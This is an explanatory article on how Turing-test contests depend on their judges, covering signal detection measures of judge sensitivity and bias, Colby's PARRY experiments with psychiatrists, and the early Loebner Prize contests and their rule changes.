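# Imitation-game contests and the dependence of AI evaluation on its judges

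## What a judge's verdict measures in an imitation game

An imitation game, or Turing test, is a text conversation after which a judge says whether a hidden party is a human or a machine. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. Since 1972 researchers and prize organisers have run versions of it with real judges, at first to test programs that relied on hand-written rules and more recently to test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Many of these contests report their result as a single figure, the share of judges whom a machine fooled. That figure depends on the judges as well as the machine, because judges differ in how well they can tell people from programs and in how ready they are to call a stranger human. AI developers depend on judges in a similar way when they rank chatbots by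 asking people which of two answers they prefer.

### Turing's game and his forecast

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with a game for a man, a woman and an interrogator. The interrogator sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and puts written questions to both. The man tries to make the interrogator identify them wrongly, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then asks whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" if a machine took the man's part.

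Later in the paper, Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. A judge who guessed would be right half the time, so his prediction allowed for judges who still did a good deal better than guessing.

Some later contests turned Turing's forecast into a rule, though his paper contains no such rule. Warwick and Shah (2015), in *Can machines think?*, hold that a machine passes if judges fail more than 30 per cent of the time to make the right identification. Jack Copeland, a philosopher who has edited Turing's papers, argues that the game between the man and the woman sets the standard, so the machine does well if judges are wrong about it as often as they are about the man.

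The choice of standard matters a great deal in practice. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) ran each of the two games 37 times with no time limit, using OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo as the machine. Judges correctly identified the machine in 36 games and the man in 16. On Copeland's reading, GPT-4-Turbo would have passed only if judges had identified it in no more than 43 per cent of games, rather than 97 per cent. Sixteen out of 37 is statistically no different from guessing, so in this sample Turing's baseline was about the same as a 50 per cent pass mark. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) lists that mark and the 70 per cent figure among the benchmarks that researchers now use.

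### Why the jury should not be expert

Turing returned to the game in January 1952, in a BBC radio discussion with the mathematician Max Newman, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. Diane Proudfoot describes the broadcast in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. In this version a jury asked the questions, and the machine would pass only if it fooled a considerable proportion of the jurors. Turing said the jurors "should not be expert about machines". He allowed the machine tricks such as pausing before an answer or making spelling mistakes. Newman suggested that it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, and Turing agreed, saying it would take at least 100 years.

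Turing gave no reason for keeping experts off the jury, but scholars have since suggested several. In *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, Gonçalves (2025) cites Turing's 1948 remark that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. Someone who knows the rules behind a machine's behaviour is unlikely to see intelligence in it, so experts would explain the machine's performance away. Gonçalves adds that with ordinary people as judges, a pass would mark a change in how the public sees machines, which Turing had also predicted. In the earlier *Passed the Turing Test*, Gonçalves (2024) interpreted the use of lay judges as a half-serious challenge to critics who were sure of human superiority.

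Copeland uses the exclusion of experts to answer a different worry, that an expert could always identify the machine with the right test. Robert French proposed such a test in 1990. People recognise a word faster just after seeing a related one ("butter" after "bread"), and French argued that no machine could reproduce this pattern without having lived a human life. Copeland replies that the reasons for excluding experts about machines apply equally to experts about minds, and that the rules allow the judge to ask questions but not to use timing equipment.

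Gonçalves has in mind experts who say "machine" too readily, while French has in mind experts who know a question that exposes machines. If fewer machines pass when a contest uses expert judges, either trait could be the reason. The organisers can't tell which unless they also count how often the experts mistook people for machines.

Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, puts less weight on who the individual judge is. He reads the "average interrogator" of Turing's 1950 paper as primarily a mathematical abstraction, the pooled verdict of many judges, and only secondarily as a typical layperson. The 1950 paper gives this some support, since Turing imagined using a number of interrogators and compiling statistics on how often they were right. But a different pool of judges may give a different average.

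### Two formats and two errors

The 1950 game is a three-party test in which the judge talks to one human and one machine at the same time and compares them. In the 1952 version, a two-party test, the judge talks to one hidden party and says whether it is human or machine, then perhaps moves on to the next.

A judge can mistake a machine for a human or a human for a machine. Writers call the first error the Eliza effect, after ELIZA, a simple 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist and seemed to some users to have human qualities. They call the second the confederate effect, because contest organisers often call their hidden humans confederates. Turing seems to have foreseen a version of the second problem. He wanted each jury to judge many times and sometimes to meet a real man, so that jurors could not simply answer "It must be a machine" every time, which would always be correct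 if they met only machines.

Copeland doubts that this safeguard is enough. He finds that judges in the two-party tests of the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest, tended strongly to classify humans as machines, presumably because they were determined not to let a program fool them. That attitude makes a machine less likely to pass, however well it talks. He considers the three-party test superior because the judge knows that exactly one of the two contestants is human.

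### Sensitivity and criterion

Psychologists use signal detection theory as a standard way to separate how well a person can distinguish two states of the world from how cautiously that person answers. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the theory applies wherever people must decide on uncertain evidence, and it is needed because plain accuracy mixes the two.

Under the theory, each conversation in the two-party test leaves the judge with an impression of how human the other party seemed, which we can picture as a point on a scale. The points for humans form a bell curve, and the points for machines form another, usually centred lower, that overlaps the first. The judge says "human" whenever the impression exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of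 the threshold relative to the midpoint between those centres.

Two observed shares are enough to estimate both. Let H be the share of humans whom the judge calls human, and F the share of machines that the judge calls human. The usual formulas, which appear in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) among many other places, are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of zero means the judge cannot tell humans from machines. The judge leans towards answering "human" when c is negative and "machine" when c is positive.

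Two judges can have the same sensitivity even if one is more suspicious than the other. In an invented example, Judge A calls 80 per cent of humans and 40 per cent of machines human, so A's sensitivity is z(0.8) − z(0.4) = 0.84 − (−0.25), or about 1.09. Judge B is more suspicious and calls only 60 per cent of humans and 20 per cent of machines human, so B's sensitivity is z(0.6) − z(0.2) = 0.25 − (−0.84), which is also about 1.09.

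| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Humans called human (H) | 80% | 60% |
| Machines called human (F) | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.29 | +0.29 |
| Correct verdicts, if humans and machines are equally common | 70% | 70% |
| Machine against a 30% threshold | passes | fails |

The two judges are equally good at the task, and the same machine passes with A and fails with B only because A is more willing to call a party human when in doubt. Both judges are right 70 per cent of the time, so on one reading of Turing's forecast the machine has met it with either of them. The forecast has more than one reading because, as Warwick and Shah acknowledge, "right identification" can mean that the judge spots the machine, or that the judge correctly sorts both the machine and the human. The 70 per cent also depends on how many of the parties are machines. If four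 in every five were machines, A would be right 64 per cent of the time and B 76 per cent.

In these terms, the dispute is over whether experts have a higher c than laypeople, as Gonçalves describes them, or a higher d′, as French does. Finding out which description fits a real panel requires both H and F, and a contest that publishes only the share of judges its machine fooled omits one of them.

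These formulas assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. They also break down when a judge catches every machine, because z(0) is infinite, and researchers then have to adjust the shares slightly away from the extremes. When each judge meets only a handful of machines, an individual's d′ is a rough estimate at best. A low d′ also does not show why a judge has trouble telling machines from humans. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a failure of encoding, where the text carries too little trace of its source, from a failure of readout, where the judge misses a trace that is there.

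Studies also differ in what they count as the signal. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), people judged whether their online teammates were AI, and a hit meant correctly identifying an AI teammate. Treating humans as the signal instead would leave d′ unchanged and reverse the sign of c.

### What a forced choice removes

In a three-party test, the judge needs no threshold because they compare the two parties and pick the one who seems more human. A general readiness to call strangers human therefore favours neither party. According to UNSW's *Alternative designs*, a guide to experiments of this type, a forced choice between two alternatives is less open to bias than a series of yes-or-no answers because it requires no threshold.

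The size of the change follows from the same model. The gap between the two impressions has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, so the judge should be right with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the normal distribution function, the inverse of z. For a d′ of 1.09, this is about 78 per cent. The machine's win rate, the share of games in which the judge picks it as the human, would therefore be about 22 per cent with either judge, compared with 40 per cent for judge A and 20 per cent for judge B in the two-party test. This assumes that each judge learns as much about each party as before, which may not be true if five minutes of questioning now have to cover two conversations.

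The judge must be made to choose which of the two parties is human, or the judge's general leaning toward one verdict will affect the result. Warwick and Shah ran three-party tests in which the judge marked each party separately as human, machine or unsure. This allowed a judge who leaned toward "human" to give that verdict to both parties.

Even judges who must choose between two texts can also lean towards one side of the screen or whichever text comes first. Zhao and colleagues measured this by showing judges two written answers to a question about a short story, one by a person and one by a GPT model, and asking which was which. Human judges had no detectable preference for either position in the experiments with GPT-4's answers. When GPT-4 was the judge and had to find the machine's answer, it leaned heavily towards the first one, with a c of −0.715 and a d′ of 0.79. A judge with those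 values would answer "the first" about 87 per cent of the time when that was correct and about 63 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Zhao and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, so this bias could not systematically favour the human or the machine, but it still lowers the judge's accuracy.

A win rate can also rise above 50 per cent. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* includes the objection that, by the logic of the game, a machine should never outperform the humans it imitates. In signal detection terms, a win rate reliably above 50 per cent means that d′ is negative, so the judges noticed a difference between the two parties but labelled them the wrong way round.

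### Verdicts with and without an answer key

The three-party verdict closely resembles the votes that now rank chatbots. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen gave judges up to five minutes with two hidden parties. Judges then said which one they thought was human, rated their confidence on a slider and typed a reason. In a pairwise vote, a rater reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A leaderboard combines many such votes into one score per model, often with a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model. Both methods ask a person to choose between two unnamed sources, and in both the choice can be biased towards one side of the screen.

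But Jones and Bergen knew which party was human, so they could mark every verdict right or wrong. H, F and everything calculated from them depend on such an answer key. The organiser of a pairwise vote has no key. The organiser can discover that raters favour the left side by swapping the positions of the answers, and that they favour longer answers by comparing votes with word counts, but cannot tell from the votes whether the longer answers were better. Human judges in the GPT-4 experiments of Zhao and colleagues also went by length, taking the longer answer for the machine's. There the key showed that they were right to do so, because GPT-4 wrote longer answers than people did.

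## PARRY, 1972: psychiatrists and computer scientists judge a simulated patient

PARRY was a program that simulated a man with paranoia in a typed interview with a psychiatrist. Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford University, built it with colleagues in the early 1970s as a theory of paranoid thinking that they could run and test. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) describes it as perhaps the first program tested in a controlled experiment modelled on Turing's game. Psychiatrists and computer scientists read transcripts of interviews with PARRY and with real patients, and about half of each group took the program for the patient.

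### How PARRY chose its replies

In *Can Expert Judges ... Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients from a Computer Simulation of Paranoid Processes?*, Colby and Hilf (1972) describe the version of PARRY they tested. The interviewer typed one sentence at a time in ordinary English. PARRY searched the sentence for words and phrases classed as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. Malevolent remarks included insults ("You are mentally ill"), talk of confinement and threats such as electric shock.

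Three numbers represented PARRY's levels of fear, anger and mistrust. An insult raised anger, a physical threat raised fear, and mistrust rose with either. Friendly or neutral remarks lowered all three. PARRY then picked a ready-made sentence from a list that suited the remark, the topic and the three current levels. For example, if anger was high and the other two were moderate, it used a list of hostile counter-attacks.

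When PARRY recognised nothing in a sentence, it asked what the interviewer meant, carried on with the current topic or started a new one. Such replies would usually suggest that the speaker had not understood, but from a paranoid patient they could pass for suspicion. *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation of Paranoid Processes* (Colby, Hilf and colleagues, 1971) records what psychiatrists said as they interviewed the program. When one asked PARRY why it had brought up the underworld, it asked what the psychiatrist knew about the underworld. The psychiatrist took this for a kind of evasiveness common in paranoia. Two questions later, the psychiatrist recognised one of PARRY's replies as a non sequitur, but suggested that the patient had perhaps become too defensive to answer directly.

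Clinicians did not attribute all of PARRY's failures to paranoia. Three who tried early versions diagnosed brain damage instead, which the team traced to the irrelevant replies PARRY gave when it misunderstood a question.

### Interviewers who did not know about the program

Eight psychiatrists each interviewed PARRY and, separately, a paranoid patient from a locked hospital ward by teletype, a typewriter connected to a computer. Colby's team told them they would be interviewing hospital patients and that typing removed cues such as tone of voice. The team did not mention a simulation or ask the psychiatrists whether they had interviewed a machine, though some suspected that the computer was doing more than passing on messages.

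After each reply, the interviewer rated how paranoid the reply was and how paranoid the patient seemed overall, each on a scale from 0 to 9. Colby and colleagues did not tell the interviewers about the program because they had learned that judges who know a program is involved ask questions designed to expose it and neglect questions that would reveal paranoia.

The team also removed some of the clues that might have identified PARRY as a program. The computer stored each message and printed it at a steady speed, so the psychiatrists could not judge by typing rhythm. One of the researchers, Sylvia Weber, corrected misspellings in the psychiatrists' questions before they reached PARRY. Colby sat with the patients and typed for any who could not.

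The team then mailed transcripts to 105 other psychiatrists, again without mentioning a computer. Each received three interviews, one with PARRY, one with a paranoid patient and one with a patient who was not paranoid. Thirty-three returned their ratings. Nearly all the ratings of the non-paranoid patients were zero, so the psychiatrists were not finding paranoia in every typed interview.

Counting interviewers and readers together, 15 psychiatrists rated PARRY as more paranoid overall than the patient, 20 rated the patient as more paranoid and 6 rated them equal. Colby and colleagues concluded that PARRY was a successful simulation. But the near-even split comes from combining two versions of the program, neither of which closely matched the patients on its own. Of the 17 psychiatrists who judged a strong version, which had delusions about the underworld, 11 rated it more paranoid than the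 patient and 2 rated it less paranoid. Of the 24 who judged a weak version, which was merely suspicious, 4 rated it more paranoid and 18 less. The team had meant the two versions to differ, and the ratings confirmed that it could adjust how paranoid PARRY seemed.

### Judges who knew about the program but could not question it

Colby and Hilf sent pairs of transcripts from the eight psychiatrists' interviews to 100 other psychiatrists, chosen at random. They explained that one interview in each pair was with a computer model and asked which one it was. Of the 41 who replied, 21 correctly identified the patient and the program, and 20 got them the wrong way round.

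Colby and Hilf expected critics to object that psychiatrists know patients but not programs, so they sent the same pairs to 100 random members of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists. Of the 67 who replied, 32 were right and 35 were wrong.

These judges made a forced choice between two transcripts, as in a three-party test. The psychiatrists were right 51 per cent of the time and the computer scientists 48 per cent, which corresponds to sensitivities (d′) of about 0.04 and −0.08, both practically zero.

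The samples were too small to establish that either group was guessing. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the psychiatrists' accuracy runs from about 36 to 66 per cent, so psychiatrists in general might be right almost two times in three. For the computer scientists it runs from 36 to 60 per cent. Pooling the two groups gives 53 right out of 108, and an interval of roughly 40 to 59 per cent. The pooled interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation assumes the verdicts were independent, but all the judges read interviews from the same eight pairs. Many of the people contacted never replied, and they may have been better or worse at the task.

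The psychiatrists knew how paranoid patients talk, which is what Colby had designed PARRY to imitate. This knowledge could even mislead them into reading a programming failure as a symptom. The computer scientists knew what programs of the time did badly, but this helped only if they also knew what a real patient would not do. In a transcript that Colby and Hilf printed, a real patient asks the psychiatrist, "What do you mean by reassuring?" PARRY fell back on much the same question when it recognised nothing in the input. A computer scientist who knew about such fallbacks could easily have taken the patient for the program.

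The psychiatrists and computer scientists who judged the transcripts could not test a suspicion by asking their own questions. A computer scientist at the teletype might have typed nonsense, repeated a question or changed the subject to something unrelated to hospitals or gangsters. The psychiatrists who conducted the interviews had no reason to do this, because they thought they were talking to patients. Questions that expose machines, like those Robert French proposed, are of little use to judges who can only read a finished conversation.

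Colby and Hilf acknowledged this limit. They suggested that the ideal judges would be experts in both psychiatry and computer science and would conduct the interviews themselves. They said that their 1971 model would fail such a test. Their experiment also had no lay judges, so it cannot show whether either kind of expertise made people better or worse at the task.

### A program that ignored the interviewer

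Colby and Hilf themselves supplied the strongest reason to doubt that PARRY's result reflected a good simulation. *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes* (1973) describes a version of PARRY that picked its replies at random. Two psychiatrists interviewed it, and the researchers sent the transcripts, paired with interviews of real patients, to 200 other psychiatrists. Of the 69 who gave a verdict, 34 were right and 35 wrong, so the random version did as well as PARRY had.

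Psychiatrists were also asked, in the same mailing, to rate the replies from 0 to 9 on several clinical scales. The random version scored much higher than the patients for thought disorder (an average of 5.94, compared with 2.99), bizarreness (4.89, compared with 2.38) and failure to understand language.

So the text did contain signs of the difference, and psychiatrists noticed them but did not know that they pointed to a machine. In Zhao and colleagues' terms, this looks like a failure of readout rather than encoding. Perhaps a more disordered transcript looks to a psychiatrist like a more disturbed patient. Colby and Hilf do not report showing the random version to computer scientists, who might have been quicker to suspect a program when replies had nothing to do with the questions.

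Psychiatrists' ratings also distinguished the ordinary PARRY from the patients. Colby and Hilf sent paired transcripts to another 400 psychiatrists and asked each to rate them on four of twelve scales. They received about 40 ratings for each scale. PARRY scored significantly higher than the patients on six scales: failure to understand language, thought disorder, bizarreness, anger, mistrust and suspiciousness. On mistrust, for instance, PARRY averaged 4.42 and the patients 2.35. The patients scored higher on delusions, averaging 3.06 to PARRY's 1.51. The other five scales, including fear and depression, showed no significant difference.

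Colby and Hilf concluded that asking judges which interviewee was the machine was too coarse a test because it did not show what to fix, whereas the ratings showed that PARRY needed to understand language better. They took some comfort in the judges' failure to tell PARRY from the patients, because they considered statistical tests somewhat biased towards finding differences. But a sample of only 41 judges could easily miss a real difference. Even if psychiatrists could pick out the program 60 per cent of the time, the results from a sample of that size would usually have looked like guessing.

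### Weizenbaum's parody and "PARRY's finesse"

In July 1974 Joseph Weizenbaum, who had written ELIZA, published a parody of PARRY in the *Communications of the ACM*. He announced a program that simulated an autistic patient and, in the passage that Shieber quotes, wrote that it "responds exactly as does an autistic patient - that is, not at all". He added that the program had the advantage of running on a typewriter with no computer attached.

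Weizenbaum and Colby were already on bad terms. According to the Computer History Museum's *The Promise of the Doctor Program*, Weizenbaum had accused Colby of copying ELIZA to make an automated therapist called Doctor. Colby thought therapy from a machine was better than no help, while Weizenbaum thought machines should not provide therapy at all.

The joke relies on a crude picture of autism, but its point about the test is sound. A patient who says nothing and a program that prints nothing produce identical transcripts, so a judge can only guess which is which. The program would pass without simulating anything in the patient's mind. How hard a program is to detect therefore depends partly on which human behaviour its author imitates.

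Colby addressed this line of criticism without naming Weizenbaum. His draft, *Criticisms of PARRY* (Colby, 1974), is dated 14 August, a month after the parody appeared. The fuller version, *Ten Criticisms of PARRY* (Colby, 1975), responds to the charges that PARRY was an illusion, that it merely recited canned lines and that its tests were too weak.

Colby accepted part of the first charge. He thought PARRY did reasonably well at being paranoid and at being a patient, but failed at being a person because it knew too little. To the charge about canned lines, he replied that a program still needs rules for choosing among them, and he cited the random version's poor thought-disorder ratings. This is a fair answer to the claim that the lines alone explained PARRY's performance. But he did not mention in that reply that psychiatrists had been unable to tell the random version from a patient, the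 weakness Weizenbaum had mocked.

Colby agreed that asking which party was the machine was not a stringent test. He wrote that nobody had worked out what distinguishes human behaviour over a teletype, so judges would accept almost anything as human. His team had also seen the opposite error in informal experiments, where ordinary judges could not distinguish a person who joked or ignored the interviewer's expectations from a program with a limited grasp of language.

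Colby preferred to track PARRY's progress with ratings. On a 0-to-9 scale of language comprehension, a newer version scored 5.48, its predecessor 5.25, and the patients 7.42. These ratings showed both that the program had improved and that it was still far from the patients' level, which a count of fooled judges would not have done.

Shieber later coined the term "PARRY's finesse" for choosing a persona that excuses a program's failures. He was writing about the first Loebner Prize contest, in 1991, which Colby also entered. Colby had chosen paranoia for scientific reasons, including that psychiatrists agree unusually well on who is paranoid, but a contestant can use the same strategy purely to win.

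Simulating a paranoid patient makes a program's mistakes less informative. In a hypothetical example, a program gives irrelevant replies to 20 questions in 100 and an ordinary person to 2, so an irrelevant reply is ten times as likely to come from the program. If the hidden human is instead a paranoid patient who gives irrelevant replies to 15 questions in 100, an irrelevant reply is only a third more likely to come from the program. Even five such replies would then be weaker evidence of a program than one was when the human was an ordinary person.

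In Colby and Hilf's experiment, the judges had good reason to expect odd answers from the human, who was a real patient. Most contests use ordinary people as their hidden humans. Even so, a judge in a two-party test who gets evasive answers may imagine a sort of person who would talk that way. Evasion should protect a program less in a three-party test, where the judge can compare the evasive party with someone who answers the questions.

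## The Loebner Prize, 1991 to 2019: how rules and judging panels changed the results

Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, offered $100,000 for the first program that judges could not tell from a person. Nobody won it, but each year's most convincing program received a smaller prize. Unlike the readers of PARRY's transcripts, Loebner Prize judges asked their own questions, and they knew that some of the hidden parties were programs. The contest ran from 1991 to 2019, and its organisers kept changing the judges, rules and scoring.

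### A contest designed to protect the programs

Loebner suggested the idea to his friend Robert Epstein, a psychologist, in 1985. Epstein later set up the contest at the Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies, a research institute in Massachusetts, with a committee that included the philosophers Daniel Dennett and W. V. Quine, and Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA. Epstein describes this in the opening chapter of *Parsing the Turing Test* (Epstein, Roberts and Beber, 2009).

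The committee spent almost two years planning. It rejected Turing's pairing of one human with one machine because a fair contest would have required an equally able human opponent for every program, and because the pairings would not have ranked the programs against each other. Instead, each judge would talk to about ten parties in turn, then rank them from least to most human-like. The program with the best median rank would win.

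Each judge also drew a line across the list to separate the supposed humans from the supposed machines. The line did not affect the prize, but it showed which parties each judge had misidentified. A ranking, like a forced choice, needs no threshold, so a judge's general suspicion of strangers could not affect who won. That suspicion could still affect where the judge drew the line, which newspapers used for their headlines.

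Committee members expected any program to fail quickly in an open conversation, so they wrote rules to help the programs. Judges had to keep to the one topic posted at each terminal and talk as they would to another person, without "trickery or guile". Referees enforced both rules but had trouble agreeing on what the rules meant. Shieber, who served as a referee, recalls one proposed standard, which was whether you would say the same thing to a stranger in the next seat on an aeroplane. By that standard, you might ask whether Washington has any zoos, but not whether it is bigger than a breadbasket.

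The choice of judges also helped the programs. The organisers advertised in Boston newspapers for people who could type, and picked ten with no expertise in computer science, including a car mechanic, a hypnotist and a teacher. According to Discover (1992), the reasoning was that such people would not recognise a program's parroting and evasions, and so could not rule out that they were talking to a rather cryptic person.

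*Turing Test, Etc* (Seibel, 1992) describes how the organisers interviewed the forty people who answered the advertisement. Applicants chatted with ELIZA on a laptop with no wires connecting it to anything. Over half said afterwards, when asked, that they had been talking to a human rather than a computer. One successful applicant, Rose-Ann San Martino, told Seibel that she went into the contest treating each party as "human until proven computer". In signal detection terms, she started with a low criterion for answering "human".

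### The verdicts in Boston

The contest took place at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991. The committee had planned for six programs and four hidden humans, but three rented computers failed to connect, and after nearly two hours the contest went ahead with two humans. Shieber writes that the delay cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven. Epstein writes that the judges changed terminals about every thirteen minutes. Both accounts could be right if the changeovers were slow.

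Ten judges and eight parties made 80 verdicts.

| Hidden party | Topic | Judges who said "human" |
|---|---|---|
| Lisette Gozo | Women's clothing | 10 of 10 |
| Cynthia Clay | Shakespeare | 7 of 10 |
| Joseph Weintraub's program | Whimsical conversation | 5 of 10 |
| Kenneth Colby's program | Problems in relationships | 2 of 10 |
| A simulated seven-year-old | Second-grade school topics | 1 of 10 |
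| Three other programs | Burgundy wines, dry martinis, small talk | 0 of 30 |

Judges called a program human in 8 of 60 verdicts (13 per cent) and called a human a machine in 3 of 20 (15 per cent). These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.1 and a criterion (c) of 0.04. As a group, the judges told people from programs fairly well and leaned towards neither answer, despite the committee's efforts to recruit people who would be easy to fool. The readers of PARRY's transcripts, who could not ask questions, had a d′ close to zero.

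The average covers a large difference between programs, since the judges' d′ was about 1.0 against Weintraub's program and about 2.6 against the other five. One headline read "Computer fools half of human panel". Under the 30 per cent rule that some later organisers took from Turing's forecast, Weintraub's program would have passed the Turing test in 1991. Weintraub advertised it as the first program to pass the test, until Dennett threatened to sue on the committee's behalf. The committee's own standard required a program's median rank to at least equal that of one of the humans, and no program met it.

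Sources disagree even on the number of errors. Shieber, Discover and Epstein's chapter all say that three judges took Clay for a machine. But Epstein counted only two in a 1992 letter that Shieber quotes, and Seibel also counted two. There were only 20 verdicts on humans, so the error rate is 15 per cent with three errors and 10 per cent with two.

At least one of these judges reasoned that "[no] human would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare". Clay often quoted long passages word for word. She had answered the same newspaper advertisement as the judges, and the organisers made her a hidden human when they discovered how much she knew.

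The way text was displayed may also have counted against Clay. Each party could send text either one character at a time or in a single burst. Her replies arrived in bursts, which Epstein thinks suggested a computer. Weintraub's program typed one letter at a time, with mistakes and corrections, and was the only program to do this convincingly. Seibel reports that another program was recognizable as a computer because it retyped a correction ten times faster than any person could.

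### Errors that the instructions forced

The organisers had told the judges to expect at least two humans and at least two programs. Once the equipment failure left exactly two humans, a judge who called Clay a machine had to call at least one program human to reach the minimum. But a judge could call a program human and still identify both humans correctly. The instructions therefore caused some confederate effects to produce Eliza effects as well. Shieber thought this might explain one or two of the eight cases in which judges mistook a program for a human.

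Epstein replied in his letter that two judges had ignored the instruction and put only one party on the human side of the line. He added that three of the five judges fooled by Weintraub's program had ranked it above at least one real human, and that the instructions could have forced a mistake in only two cases. Shieber answered that those two cases were exactly his point and that the choice of topic explained the program's high rankings.

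The dispute makes little difference to the total. Without the two possibly forced errors, judges would have called programs human in 6 of 60 verdicts, or 10 per cent. Epstein's point about the rankings is stronger than Shieber allowed. The rule requiring at least two humans applied to where judges drew the line between humans and programs, not to how they ordered the list, so some judges did find Weintraub's program more human than a person, whatever the reason.

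### Spectators who were harder to fool

About 200 people watched the conversations on large screens, and 77 of them handed in forms with their verdicts. Only five, or 7 to 8 per cent of those who gave a verdict on Weintraub's program, called it human, compared with half of the judges. Five out of 70 took Clay for a machine. Spectators who claimed expertise in computer science did no better than the rest.

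This may not show that expertise did not matter, because Epstein notes that the spectators could talk to one another. An expert who recognised one of ELIZA's old tricks could have pointed it out to others nearby, which would have raised the laypeople's scores to the experts' level. Shieber reports that people at the event generally believed computer experts could easily tell the programs from the people. Nobody tested this by giving a separate panel of experts the same conversations.

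### Why judges could not catch out "whimsical conversation"

Weintraub's program, PC Therapist III, stored thousands of quotations and used a set of rules to turn a judge's words back into a question. The results were often garbled. When one judge asked if it could give a direct answer for once, it replied, "You like to think I once just answer you, don't you?"

A program that claimed to discuss dry martinis could fail obviously. One judge asked such a program what gin was made of and which foods went with a martini, and got five useless replies in a row, the last two identical. The winning program's topic was whimsical conversation, and almost any irrelevant reply can pass as whimsy. Shieber called this strategy "PARRY's finesse", and Epstein concedes that the program may have won for the wrong reasons, because people make allowances for jesters. One of the judges it fooled, a Harvard graduate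 student quoted in Christian's *Mind vs. Machine* (2011), found it "weird and funny, in a normal sort of way".

The ban on trickery removed the remaining ways to expose the program. At the press conference, Shieber asked Weintraub, the program's author, how he would have unmasked it. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later. Shieber pointed out that the rules forbade this. Weintraub then suggested asking the same question several times, which the rules also forbade.

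Epstein writes that the committee favoured programs with clear subjects in 1992. Shieber records in a postscript that only three programs entered the second contest and that Weintraub's nevertheless won again with the same strategy, this time under the heading "men vs. women".

### Shieber's critique and Loebner's reply

Shieber also argued that the prize should not exist in this form. He compared it with the Kremer prize for human-powered flight, which a British industrialist set up in 1959 and which was won in 1977. That prize had a clear purpose, and the task was only just beyond what engineers could do. Shieber then imagined a prize for human-powered flight in Leonardo da Vinci's day, with a competition every year and a guaranteed winner. The first winner puts springs on his shoes. With only a year until the next contest, nobody has time to invent the wing, so everyone builds bigger springs.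 Twenty-five years later the head of the committee announces that the field has made little progress, much as Epstein had said of conversational programs after the Boston contest.

Shieber's second objection was that limiting the topic did not make the task fundamentally easier. A conversation about Washington can turn to architecture, crime or marmosets. One judge asked Clay why people called Mario Cuomo, then governor of New York, "Hamlet on the Hudson", and the referees could not agree whether this was a question about Shakespeare. Shieber would instead have given the prize money to occasional discoveries that a committee of experts considered important.

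Loebner replied in an essay, *Why a Loebner Prize*, that a dependable annual prize would give people time for long-term work because there would always be another contest, and that weak early winners would encourage others to enter. He also defended the springs, arguing that serious work on them might have led to a better understanding of stress and strain, and to a softer ride for Mozart, who complained about the mail coach to Vienna. He wrote that his main purpose was to develop the Turing test itself, which people had discussed for decades but never run.

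Loebner has a good case on that last point. Epstein's committee found that Turing had not specified in his paper how many verdicts would be enough or how to match humans with machines, and it found this only because it had to run a contest. The prize was less successful at advancing AI. Hutchens, who entered two of his own programs in 1996, judged in *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating* (1997) that the entrants were no more capable than programs from thirty years earlier. An entrant only had to beat that year's rivals, and for several years a stock of jokes was enough to win.

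Dennett also defended the contest by saying it would teach people something about social psychology, though little about AI for a long time. Shieber answered that nobody had designed it as a controlled experiment. Later rule changes made it even less like one.

### New rules and new panels

The third contest still gave each terminal a topic. Education Week (1994) lists abortion, pets, cooking and bad marriage among the topics, and reports that referees again moved around the room.

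In 1995 the organisers dropped the topic limits, let judges ask trick questions or type gibberish, and changed the panel. According to Hutchens, every judge that year worked in the computer industry, and most were computer journalists. The programs did considerably worse than before.

Hutchens mentions both changes. The new rules allowed the questions that expose a program, and the new judges would think to ask them. It is impossible to say how much each change contributed, because the organisers had neither lay judges with free questioning nor industry judges under the old restrictions for comparison.

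The new rules also affected what programmers built. Thomas Whalen had won in 1994 with a system that answered questions on a single topic. For the open contest he gave his program the persona of a cleaner who could barely read and worked nights, which explained why the character knew nothing from books, newspapers or prime-time television. He designed the program to interest the judge in a story about a boss who suspected the cleaner of stealing a radio. It could handle questions about the story but little else. In one conversation it swore at the judge, then answered the judge's protests with "I don't know" and "Huh?". Weintraub's program won again, and Whalen blamed his loss on his refusal to use non sequiturs.

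Loebner recalled in a 2001 email, *Re: Turing Test question*, that the members of the prize committee had all resigned together. After the resignations, he required the grand prize winner to handle sound and images, and AI enthusiasts protested furiously online.

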